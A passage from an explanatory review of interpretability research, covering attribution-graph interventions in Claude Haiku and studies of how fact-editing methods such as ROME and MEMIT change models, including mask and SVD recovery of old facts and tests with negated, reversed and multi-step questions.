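Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions comes from the method. Suppose a graph runs from feature A to B to C and then to a word. If the experimenter suppresses A with attention fixed, B is almost guaranteed to fall, because A's direct effect on B uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say this step comes "for free" and the real test is what happens to C and the word. So it is weak evidence that the Texas features fall when Dallas is suppressed, and much better evidence that the output changes from *Austin* to *Albany* and *Sacramento*. Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the output as the most important check.

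The experimenters also usually tried an intervention over different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect, and they chose its strength by what worked. These choices gave them far less freedom than an optimiser has over thousands of numbers, and can't easily explain why each place led to its own capital. But they do mean the percentages don't measure how much Haiku normally relies on the Texas step.

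If the Texas features made up the whole intermediate step, setting them to zero should have been enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples, and in the poem they went as far as −10 and −15. They suspect that the features play the expected role but capture only part of the mechanism, so a larger change has to make up for the missing part. A strongly reversed signal could also do harm of its own, as with the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. It may actively push the model away from *Austin*, so the drop to 6 per cent doesn't show that the direct route from Dallas would be too weak by itself.

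### Where the substitute may differ from the model

The direct route complicates the claim that Haiku reasons in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that both routes coexist, and they found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. The interventions are evidence that the two-step route exists, but they don't show how much it contributes to the normal answer.

The shortcut may also be more than one step in Haiku. A cross-layer feature can write to many later layers at once, so it can stand in for a chain of steps in the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. In the separate version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also later reinforced each other, which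 doesn't appear in the cross-layer graph. The number of steps in a graph therefore depends partly on the tool. Since the cross-layer tool tends to shorten paths, it is more likely to have left out steps between Dallas and *Austin* than to have added the Texas one.

More general tests give the graphs moderate support. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in each graph for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the actual effects on later features and those the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer.

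Holding attention patterns fixed leaves out another part of the computation. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there. In some prompts, that missing step is the main thing to explain. When Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered *B*. The graph traced this answer to the letter B next to 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In an obfuscated request for malicious code, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

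Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes and add that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate representation of Texas on this prompt, but it provides little evidence of how often the model answers such questions that way.

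It also adds little to what is known about how models store single facts. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced *Michael Jordan plays the sport of* to two parallel paths, one from Jordan to basketball and one from the word *sport* to sports in general. Suppressing either path greatly changed the answer but affected the other path much less. They found a complex set of mechanisms for the features active at *Jordan* and put them into one group. ROME writes its new value for the Space Needle at this same stage of processing, which the graph shows as a single box.

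### Open models and newer tools

Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers have applied the method to open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free program, builds the graphs and lets users set features to any value. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where a graph takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes to build. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to a version of Gemma 3 that handles images. Grouping features by hand remains a weak point because it depends on the researcher's judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of it.

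*DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the graphs to image generators and checks them by removing one source at a time from the original model. The median rank correlations between predicted and actual effects in three generators were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57, close to the 0.72 for language models, although the tests differ in detail. The graphs evidently predict much about the original networks, but far from everything.

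A replacement model may not be necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied ordinary neurons, looking at what each adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Models recalled facts through several paths, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. If these findings hold up, researchers could test intermediate steps on the model's own neurons and avoid the doubts about a replacement model.

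In 2025, Anthropic's researchers called their method a "stepping stone" and expected something better than cross-layer transcoders to follow. They have since turned to techniques that read out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced these techniques. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported a version that more reliably finds the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt.

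The larger aim has changed too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

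## What happens inside a model after a fact is edited

A weight edit is permanent, unlike the feature swaps in Haiku, so researchers can keep testing the edited model to find out what happened to the old fact. The edit may have overwritten the fact, so that the link between the Space Needle and Seattle no longer exists anywhere in the network, or it may have suppressed the fact, so that the network can still compute *Seattle* but a stronger signal for *Paris* overrides it. The model's ordinary answers are the same in both cases.

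In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts. Their main evidence is that deleting one fixed set of weights undoes most edits, whatever the edits are about. For example, if an edit changed Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton, the deletion should bring *radium* back.

### One mask for thousands of edits

A binary mask contains a 1 or a 0 for every weight in a matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps the weights marked 1 and sets the others to zero. Zeroing a weight removes its original value along with any change the edit made, so applying a mask doesn't restore the original matrix.

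Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits from CounterFact, covering ten relations, and trained a single mask for all of them. At each training step, they put the edited matrix for one fact into the model and adjusted only the mask. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together and masked only the last of the edited layers.

Let *o* be the old answer, *o*∗ the new one and P the probabilities in the masked model. Training minimises

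loss = β KL + max(0, *s* − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − log(P(*o*) / P(*o*∗)))

KL measures how much the masked model's output probabilities differ from the unedited model's, and β is fixed at 3.26. The middle term penalises the mask if *s*, the share of weights it deletes, exceeds 10 per cent. The last term reaches zero once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one. If the old answer has a probability of 0.30 and the new one 0.03, the logarithm of their ratio is 2.3 and the term is 0.7.

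During training, the mask's entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns them into zeros and ones, so the final share of deleted weights can differ from 10 per cent. The table gives results for 1,700 ROME edits and 1,000 MEMIT edits, none of which were used in training.

| Editor | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer (%) | Old answer beats new one (%) | Same top word as unedited model (%) |
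|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. The mask also partly repaired the damage ROME does to GPT-2 XL's general ability to predict text. Perplexity was 17.8 before editing, 44.5 after editing and 25.7 with the mask. One edit raised perplexity to almost 22 million, and the mask reduced it to 55.

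Other researchers have confirmed the result. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained masks of this kind for five editing methods on three models. On unseen facts, the masked model's top word matched the unedited model's in 62 to 83 per cent of cases.

Both measures make recovery look somewhat better than it is. Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the true object to the false one in only about 78 per cent of CounterFact records, according to Meng and colleagues, so cancelling the edits might score about that much. Matching the top word is a stricter test, but the word that the mask restored must often have been something other than the right answer, because unedited GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of just 4.5 per cent on 1,000 prompts.

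### A mask trained to restore the old answer

The objection to inferring a location from a successful edit also applies to the mask. ROME optimises a vector to produce *Paris*, and the mask is trained to produce *Seattle* by deleting weights. Training can keep or delete each of the roughly 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL's masked matrix, so it might find a pattern of deletions that produces the old answers to the training questions even if the edited model no longer contained them.

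Success on unseen facts answers this part of the objection. A fixed pattern of deletions can't contain the mother tongue of a person who wasn't in the training set, so anything specific to that person must come from the edited model. This differs from a ROME edit, where the optimiser supplies the new answer.

But the unseen facts came from the same ten relations, and many probably had the same answers as training facts. The 3,000 training facts have only 236 different correct answers, and the 1,700 test facts have 204. A mask could therefore do fairly well by favouring words that are often right, such as the most common languages. To test this, Holmov and colleagues applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits from ten other relations. In GPT-2 XL, the old answer won in 77 per cent of cases, close to the original 82, so this shortcut explains little there. In LLaMA-3.2, it won in only 59 per cent,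 down from 79. A mask that destroyed the new association and left the model to guess between the two answers would score about 50.

Testing the mask on unseen facts also can't show that it restores the original mechanism. The mask might bring back the old answer through a dormant pathway, or by making a change that counteracts the edit. The masked weights contain little of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the edit, a measure of its overall size, is 18.47 for the full matrix and 1.85 for the masked positions. If the edit were spread evenly over the matrix, its norm for a tenth of the positions would be about 5.8. So the mask mostly deletes values that the model had learned before the edit.

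The MEMIT results are also hard to explain as simple removal of the edit. MEMIT spreads its change over five layers of GPT-2 XL, and the mask applies only to the last of them, so roughly four fifths of the intended change is still in place when the model gives the old answer.

A mask that removed only what an edit had added should have little effect on an unedited model. Baser and colleagues tested this with 15 combinations of model and mask, and factual recall fell in 14. GPT-2 XL answered 21.7 per cent of questions correctly without a mask and between 4.4 and 14.3 per cent with one. The masks therefore interfere with the model's ordinary recall of facts, so they are a poor guide to how the unedited model works.

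The mask may use unusual means, but part of the computation after it looks more like the unedited model's. The deletions cluster in a few of the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's residual stream. In the five dimensions that the mask affects most, the edit had moved the values in later layers away from those of the unedited model, and the mask brought them back towards those values.

### Too much attention to the edited subject

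To find out how an edit makes the model produce the new answer, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a single layer's contribution to measure how much that layer adds directly to a given word's score. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer that ROME edits adds 0.13 to the score of the right answer. After an edit, it adds 4.55 to the score of the new answer, 35 times as much.

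The attention layers after the edit also add much more to the new answer than they normally would to the right one. In LLaMA-3.2, the rise at the edited layer is modest, and the jump in attention's contribution comes later, in layers 19 to 21. The MLP layers after the edit behave much more alike for old and new answers. Applying the mask largely removes the excess from attention in both models.

Holmov and colleagues conclude from this that edits work by "over-attention". The edited layer produces an exaggerated signal, and later attention heads respond to it so strongly that the original fact can't reach the output. They think this also explains why edits often fail to change the answers to related questions.

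The size of the signal isn't surprising, because ROME optimises it to make the new answer probable. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 4.5 per cent for original facts to 87 per cent for edited ones. In LLaMA-3.2, it rose only from about 0.002 to 0.02 per cent. The new answer there is more probable than the old one but still very unlikely, so it would be wrong to say that the signal dominates the output in both models.

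The term "over-attention" can mean that an attention head contributes more because it gives a token more weight, or because the vector it copies from that token has grown. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.2 and copies a vector worth 1 point to the answer's score, so it contributes 0.2 points. If an edit makes the vector worth 10 points, the head contributes 2 points, even though its attention weight hasn't changed. The logit lens can't show which of the two caused an increase.

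Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the attention weights directly and found that they do increase. They were studying a side effect of editing: after ROME edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, mentioning the tower in a prompt can make the model place the Louvre there too. When prompts mentioned the edited subject, the share of cases in which GPT-J preferred the right answer for another landmark or similar subject fell from 62.0 per cent before the edit to 30.4 per cent after it. Without the mention, the edit changed the share by only about three percentage points.

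The wrong answer tended to be more probable when some head had shifted more of its attention to the last token of the edited subject, with a correlation of 0.55. When Wang and colleagues copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten layers of the edited model, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54 per cent on one test and 90 per cent on the other. Excess attention to that token therefore causes much of the damage to other answers.

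The same researchers provide evidence that the edit mostly doesn't need this excess attention to the subject. They added a penalty to ROME's search for *v*∗ to discourage vectors that draw more attention to the subject than any head in that layer of the unedited model gave it. The score for other subjects rose from 30.4 to 49.4 per cent. The edit's own success rate hardly changed, from 99.88 to 99.76 per cent, and success on paraphrases fell from 99.6 to 96.4 per cent. The penalty reduces the excess attention without eliminating it, so the edit could still need a small amount.

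A test by Holmov and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. When they kept the mask active while ROME made its edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They argue that most edits should still have worked if ROME could get its signal past the masked positions, so the mechanism that the mask blocks must be necessary.

They don't report the same test with a random mask of equal size, which would show how much of the fall comes from deleting any tenth of the matrix. That deletion probably explains only part of the fall, since simpler rules for choosing weights had to delete many more of them to reverse most edits. But training selected these positions because deleting them defeats ROME edits, so it isn't very surprising that deleting them also defeats new ones. More than a third of the edits still succeeded. The test shows that the mask is an effective defence against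 ROME at this matrix, but not that excess attention is the reason.

### Other ways of getting the old answer back

A few words at the start of a prompt can make an edited model return to its old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited Llama 3 answers "Trump", but when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", it answers "Biden" again.

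When the prompt began with a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer, AlphaEdit's edits reverted in 72.5 per cent of cases and ROME's in 55.0 per cent. Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases where at least one of three editing methods had already failed this way, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

Their analysis helps show where the old answer comes from. At the last token of the subject, the new answer still ranked above the old one in the early layers. Certain attention heads in later layers then added the old answer at the end of the prompt. Switching off those heads in the ROME-edited model lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent.

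However, every prefix either contained the old answer or described it. The attention heads may have copied *Biden* from the prompt, which a model could do even if the edit had erased the fact that he was president. Using a prefix about a third politician would help separate copying from recall of the old fact. If the model then answered with that politician's name, the reversion would be copying.

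Baser and colleagues avoided this problem by learning a single prefix that goes in front of every question, so it can't contain the individual answers. The prefix is made of 16 vectors instead of words. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top word matched the unedited model's in 80 per cent of cases. With a prefix made of ordinary text, the top words matched in 49 per cent.

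This shows that recovery doesn't require changing the weights, although the prefix, like the mask, was trained. The prefix also improved the answers of unedited models. When Baser and colleagues put it before questions to these models, the average share of correct answers rose from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the prefix making factual answers more likely in general. They caution that recovering an old answer doesn't show that the knowledge is still intact in any particular internal representation.

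Their measurements suggest that the prefix weakens a MEMIT edit by altering the neurons' activations at the subject, so that they match the edit's key less well. This reduced the edit's contribution by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama 3. The reduction was similar for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit was not enough to restore the old answer. In the successful cases, some other part of the computation had to supply it.

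The best reply to doubts about trained interventions is a method that involves no training. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest:

*W*′ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each σ gives the size of its term, and *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1. A ROME edit adds a large rank-one matrix, so it should appear among the first terms. Youssef and colleagues deleted those terms without using the original weights or any information about the edit.

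In GPT-2 XL, deleting only the first term restored the original top word in 87 per cent of 310 cases, and deleting the first eleven restored it in 94.5 per cent. The best results were 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63 per cent in Qwen2.5. Choosing the best number of terms for each model after seeing the results inflates these figures slightly, but it leaves far less freedom to fit the results than a mask with 10 million entries. Some answers came back only approximately. After an edit about David Beckham, the original "soccer player" returned as "footballer", and a singer's country of citizenship returned as the United States instead of Canada.

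Edits can also be undone selectively, at least in part. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, then trained a method to reverse 50 of them by shrinking individual entries of the largest terms' vectors. The top word matched the original model's for 96 per cent of those 50 facts and stayed as edited for 74 per cent of the others. So although one mask can defeat most edits, some edits in a matrix can be reversed while most of the others remain, and they may not share a mechanism even if they share a weakness.

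Jiang and colleagues also forced edited models to begin with the original model's first word. ROME-edited models then matched the original on 39 to 55 per cent of the words that followed. This is weaker evidence that the old fact remains, because the first word may determine the rest, much as *Greece* tends to follow *Athens*.

### Overwritten in one matrix, available elsewhere

These results don't show that ROME leaves the old contents of the edited matrix untouched. The old output for the edited key cancels out of ROME's formula and can't be recovered from the edited matrix. Let *q* = C⁻¹*k*∗. The edit adds a multiple of *q*ᵀ to each row of the matrix. Suppose the matrix before the edit had been *W* + *aq*ᵀ instead of *W*, for any nonzero column vector *a*. Its output for *k*∗ would have been different, but the edit would have cancelled the *aq*ᵀ term, so the edited matrix would be the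 same.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit turned a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). If the matrix had started with rows (5, 0) and (7, 1), the same edit would have added (−5, 0) to each row and produced the same result. Nobody could tell from the edited matrix whether the key (1, 0) used to produce (1, 0) or (5, 7).

ROME overwrites the matrix's output for the edited key, although a trace of the old output could survive in *v*∗, since the optimiser finds that vector by running the unedited model. MEMIT only approximates its target, so it may leave part of the old output in each layer. The claim that edits suppress facts without overwriting them is therefore wrong about how a ROME-edited matrix responds to the edited key, but it may still be right about the network as a whole.

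The old answer could come from the edited matrix itself, because keys from real prompts don't match *k*∗ exactly and the matrix maps their components in other directions much as it did before. It could also come from other layers, which ROME doesn't change.

To recover the original answers, Youssef and colleagues deleted the first term, which removed the matrix's entire response to inputs along *v*₁, both what the edit added and anything that was there before. In GPT-2 XL, this term was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the original top word came back in 87 per cent of cases. The unedited model could evidently have produced most of its answers without the part of the matrix that ROME rewrites.

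A comparison by Holmov and colleagues is evidence that other layers can supply the old answer. Besides training masks, they deleted parts of the edited matrix according to simple rules. When they deleted whole columns of weights, they had to remove 90 to 100 per cent of the matrix before the old answer beat the new one in 90 per cent of cases. By then the edited MLP layer contributes almost nothing, so the preference for the old answer must come from elsewhere in the network.

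This measure only compares two words, and with the source of the new answer gone, the old one may need only a slight advantage. It doesn't show that the model can still recall every fact well. But the result fits the causal tracing finding that restoring a single MLP layer had a negligible effect, and evidence that unedited models can retrieve facts through more than one set of layers.

A ROME edit seems to replace one matrix's response to a particular key with a new response that outweighs what the remaining layers still contribute towards the old answer.

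### What the edit shows about the original mechanism

ROME changes no attention heads, so the new answer has to reach the end of the prompt through existing ones. Like the agreement between tracing and editing, this supports the information-flow part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about which heads normally carry the answer, because the edit also changes how strongly they attend to the subject.

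We learn much less from the edit about where the old answer came from. The logit lens doesn't measure a layer's indirect contributions, so despite the figure of 0.13 for unedited GPT-2 XL, the layer may have helped recall the fact, perhaps by supplying a property of the landmark that later layers turned into the name of a city. But the layer's direct contribution is 35 times as large after the edit, so the edited model isn't producing *Paris* in the way it used to produce *Seattle*.

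The recovery experiments, especially those that involve no training, are better evidence about the original mechanism than the edits are. They indicate that ROME can succeed by editing a matrix even when the model didn't need that matrix's response to the edited key to produce its original answer.

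## Asking an edited model negated and related questions

In the recovery experiments, researchers look for the old answer inside an edited model. They can also ask the model questions whose answers should follow from the new fact. If ROME rewrote the place in the network that *Seattle* came from, one might expect every answer that depended on *Seattle* to change too.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple test of negation. The actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was French, and one CounterFact edit changes the model's answer to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with *English*, as intended, but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with *English*.

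### Four combinations of edit and test

Liu and colleagues made two kinds of edit, training the model to write *English* after "is" in one and after "is not" in the other. They tested each edited model with both prompts. The model should write *English* when the prompt matches the edit and something else when it doesn't.

They tested nine editing methods from the ROME family, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They counted only exact matches with the new answer, which is stricter than checking whether the new answer is more probable than the old one.

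In a second test, they gave the model the whole statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true or false. The table gives the results for MEMIT, in per cent. The middle columns show how often the model wrote the new answer, and the last column shows how often it labelled the new statement true.

| Model and dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Judged true |
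|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 14.9 |
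| Qwen2.5, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |

The other editors did little better. On CounterFact in Llama 3, all nine produced the new answer on 67 to 77 per cent of the negated prompts.

The results on Wiki-Counterfact don't fit well with Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset. After ordinary edits, Llama 3 wrote the new answer on only 4 to 8 per cent of the dataset's negated prompts. It mostly wrote neither the new answer nor the old one, although it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 76 to 81 per cent of cases.

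### The comparison with adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack can add faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The picture looks no more like a gibbon than before, so the attack must have found a shortcut in the network. Liu and colleagues argue that editing has the same form, since it makes a small change chosen to steer the output to a target. The edit is optimised to produce *English* on prompts about Darrieux, and the optimisation includes no prompt about her where *English* would be wrong. Nothing in that process therefore pushes the effect to depend on the word "is".

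The usual benchmarks don't reveal the problem either. CounterFact has no prompts where the new answer would be wrong for the edited subject. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* similarly reports that none of 1,689 questions from three datasets required a model to ignore the edit to answer correctly.

How these editors work supports part of the argument. A ROME edit acts at *Darrieux*, before the model reaches "is" or "is not", so it adds the same vector in both prompts, and only later computation can respond to the negation. But the same would be true of *French* if the unedited model retrieved it at that token. If an edited model fails the negation test, its later layers don't handle the new vector properly, but the edit may still be in the right place.

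The analogy with attacks is also limited, because ROME's edits largely carry over to reworded prompts and longer passages, which an arbitrary shortcut would be unlikely to do.

The true-or-false test reveals more in one respect, because the correct answer is *True*, a word the edit never promoted. To pass, the model has to use the new fact for something other than writing *English*. The low scores suggest it often can't. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes a similar pattern as "surface compliance", in which editing methods reproduce the target outputs without overwriting what the model stores internally.

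These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the unedited models would label their own old answers true. The models were told to act as strict fact-checkers, and a model given that instruction may reject many statements it would complete correctly. The scoring also lowers the results somewhat, because Liu and colleagues excluded statements that a model labelled true both before and after the edit but kept those it labelled true before and false afterwards. If a model labels 20 of 100 new statements true before editing and 60 afterwards, including 15 of the original 20, this rule gives 45 out of 85, or 53 per cent. Excluding all 20 would give 45 out of 80, or 56 per cent.

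### How unedited models handle "not"

The negation test has a similar but larger gap, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models write *French* after "is not". If the unedited models do so about as often as the edited models write *English*, the failure isn't specific to editing.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight unedited models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate, 71 per cent, and on questions from the editing benchmark RippleEdits it repeated its answer 86.5 per cent of the time. Among newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40 per cent of cases and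 GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 per cent.

On these figures, the edited Llama 3 is not clearly worse than a closely related unedited model. Editing may still make the weakness worse. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and ROME can make the new answer far more probable than the old one. They also found that negation normally works partly by reducing certain heads' attention to words such as *Spain*. Edits, however, can increase attention to the subject.

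*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts about categories, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 scored the right answer higher on 95.2 per cent of the positive prompts and 50.5 per cent of the negated ones, but adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction 97.4 per cent of the time. When Zhou and colleagues stopped later attention layers from reading most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to as much as 67.8 per cent. The model had processed the "not", but later attention heads often overrode it. An edited fact could fail on negated prompts for the same reason, even if the edit were in the right place.

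Some older evidence, however, suggests that the edits cause most of the failures. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested models on completing negated statements, which are closer in form to the Darrieux prompt than Yoon and colleagues' questions are. The rate of wrong completions was below 0.15 for models of every size, though it rose with size. The conclusion about the edits depends on a similarly low rate for Llama 3 on CounterFact.

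A simple control is missing. An experimenter could add "not" to prompts that the unedited model completes correctly and count how often it still gives the same answer. Comparing original and edited answers of similar probability would then show whether editing does any harm beyond making the model more confident.

Editing methods can't easily fix models' difficulty with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write negated facts into models. This slightly improved the models' judgements of negated text, but on one test it made their judgements of ordinary text worse.

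### Reversed statements

Meng and colleagues had already reported that a ROME edit works in only one direction. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to measure this. In one example, an edit makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. They then ask the model "What is the capital of England?", and the answer should now be *Paris*. They kept only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer to the reversed question, here *London*.

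In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit produced the new fact 98.45 per cent of the time when asked in the direction of the edit and 0.88 per cent of the time when asked in reverse. Most editing methods didn't even raise the probability of the reversed answer. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, reached 51.78 per cent in reverse.

Meng and colleagues' account of storage would predict this failure. If an MLP layer looks up facts by subject, an edit keyed to *Paris* should have little effect on a question that mentions only England. The edit also leaves the model's association between *London* and England in place.

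Ordinary training has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues cite research on the "reversal curse", which found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't learn that "B is A". The right answer to the reversed question was no more likely than a random one. Many facts that models can state in both directions presumably appeared both ways in their training text. An edit that supplies one direction may therefore accurately reproduce one stored association, in the right place, and leave the reverse association unchanged.

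*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* distinguishes whether a model can represent a reversed fact from whether an edit fitted to one key can reach it. As a remedy, it proposes writing keys from both sides of the statement. Reversal failures also occur in models that can use text on both sides of a word, so left-to-right processing isn't the only cause. How a model represents relations may matter more. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links bilinear representation to fewer reversal failures and to edits that spread more consistently.

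### Related facts

RippleEdits covers more kinds of consequence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, illustrate it with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Several other answers should then change:

- Nicholas's siblings should include Prince (a logical consequence).
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Nicholas's (the edited fact is the first of two steps).
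- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Nicholas (the edited fact is the second step, because Prince founded the label).

The benchmark also checks that the edit works for the name Prince Roger Nelson, that the model still names Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister, and that its answer about his mother hasn't changed. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test questions whose original answers the model had produced before the edit. Unlike the negation test, this controls for gaps in the model's knowledge.

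Edits to facts about well-known subjects carried over least to related questions. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model got 53.8 per cent of the logical tests right for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better overall, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on average in LLaMA.

Newer editors do little better on related questions. In *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit scores 21 per cent on the logical tests for popular subjects, 48 per cent when the edited fact is the first step and zero when it is the second. On the same measures, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports 19, 45 and zero per cent for MEMIT in Llama 3, and 6, 39 and zero in Qwen2.5. In an August 2026 comparison in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Qwen2.5-7B's overall RippleEdits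 score was 15.2 per cent before editing, 14.5 with ROME, 16.8 with AlphaEdit and 43.8 with the fact supplied in the prompt.

An edit that acts too early would explain the zeros. When a question mentions the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model has to work out that this is Prince before it can look up his siblings. If it identifies him in layers above the edited ones, it never uses the new association. But the original study found no such gap on average. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored about 38 per cent whether the edited fact was the first step or the second. The newer tests used only 100 edits each, so the zeros may partly reflect which questions were left after filtering.

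### Questions with several steps

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of two to four facts. One question was which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The original chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model already associates Watt with that university, so the answer should become *Beijing*.

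Zhong and colleagues used only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall individually. The unedited model correctly answered only 40.5 per cent of the questions that combined these facts, so combining them is a large part of the difficulty. After ROME edits, it correctly answered 7.4 per cent, although it could still recall every fact in 84.6 per cent of the chains.

The gap narrowed when the model wrote out its reasoning. The unedited model then scored 39.5 per cent and the ROME-edited model 19.9, about half that. Writing out the steps puts the intermediate names into the text, where an edit keyed to one of those names can take effect. The edited model could evidently use the new facts in many cases where it had failed to combine them without writing out the steps.

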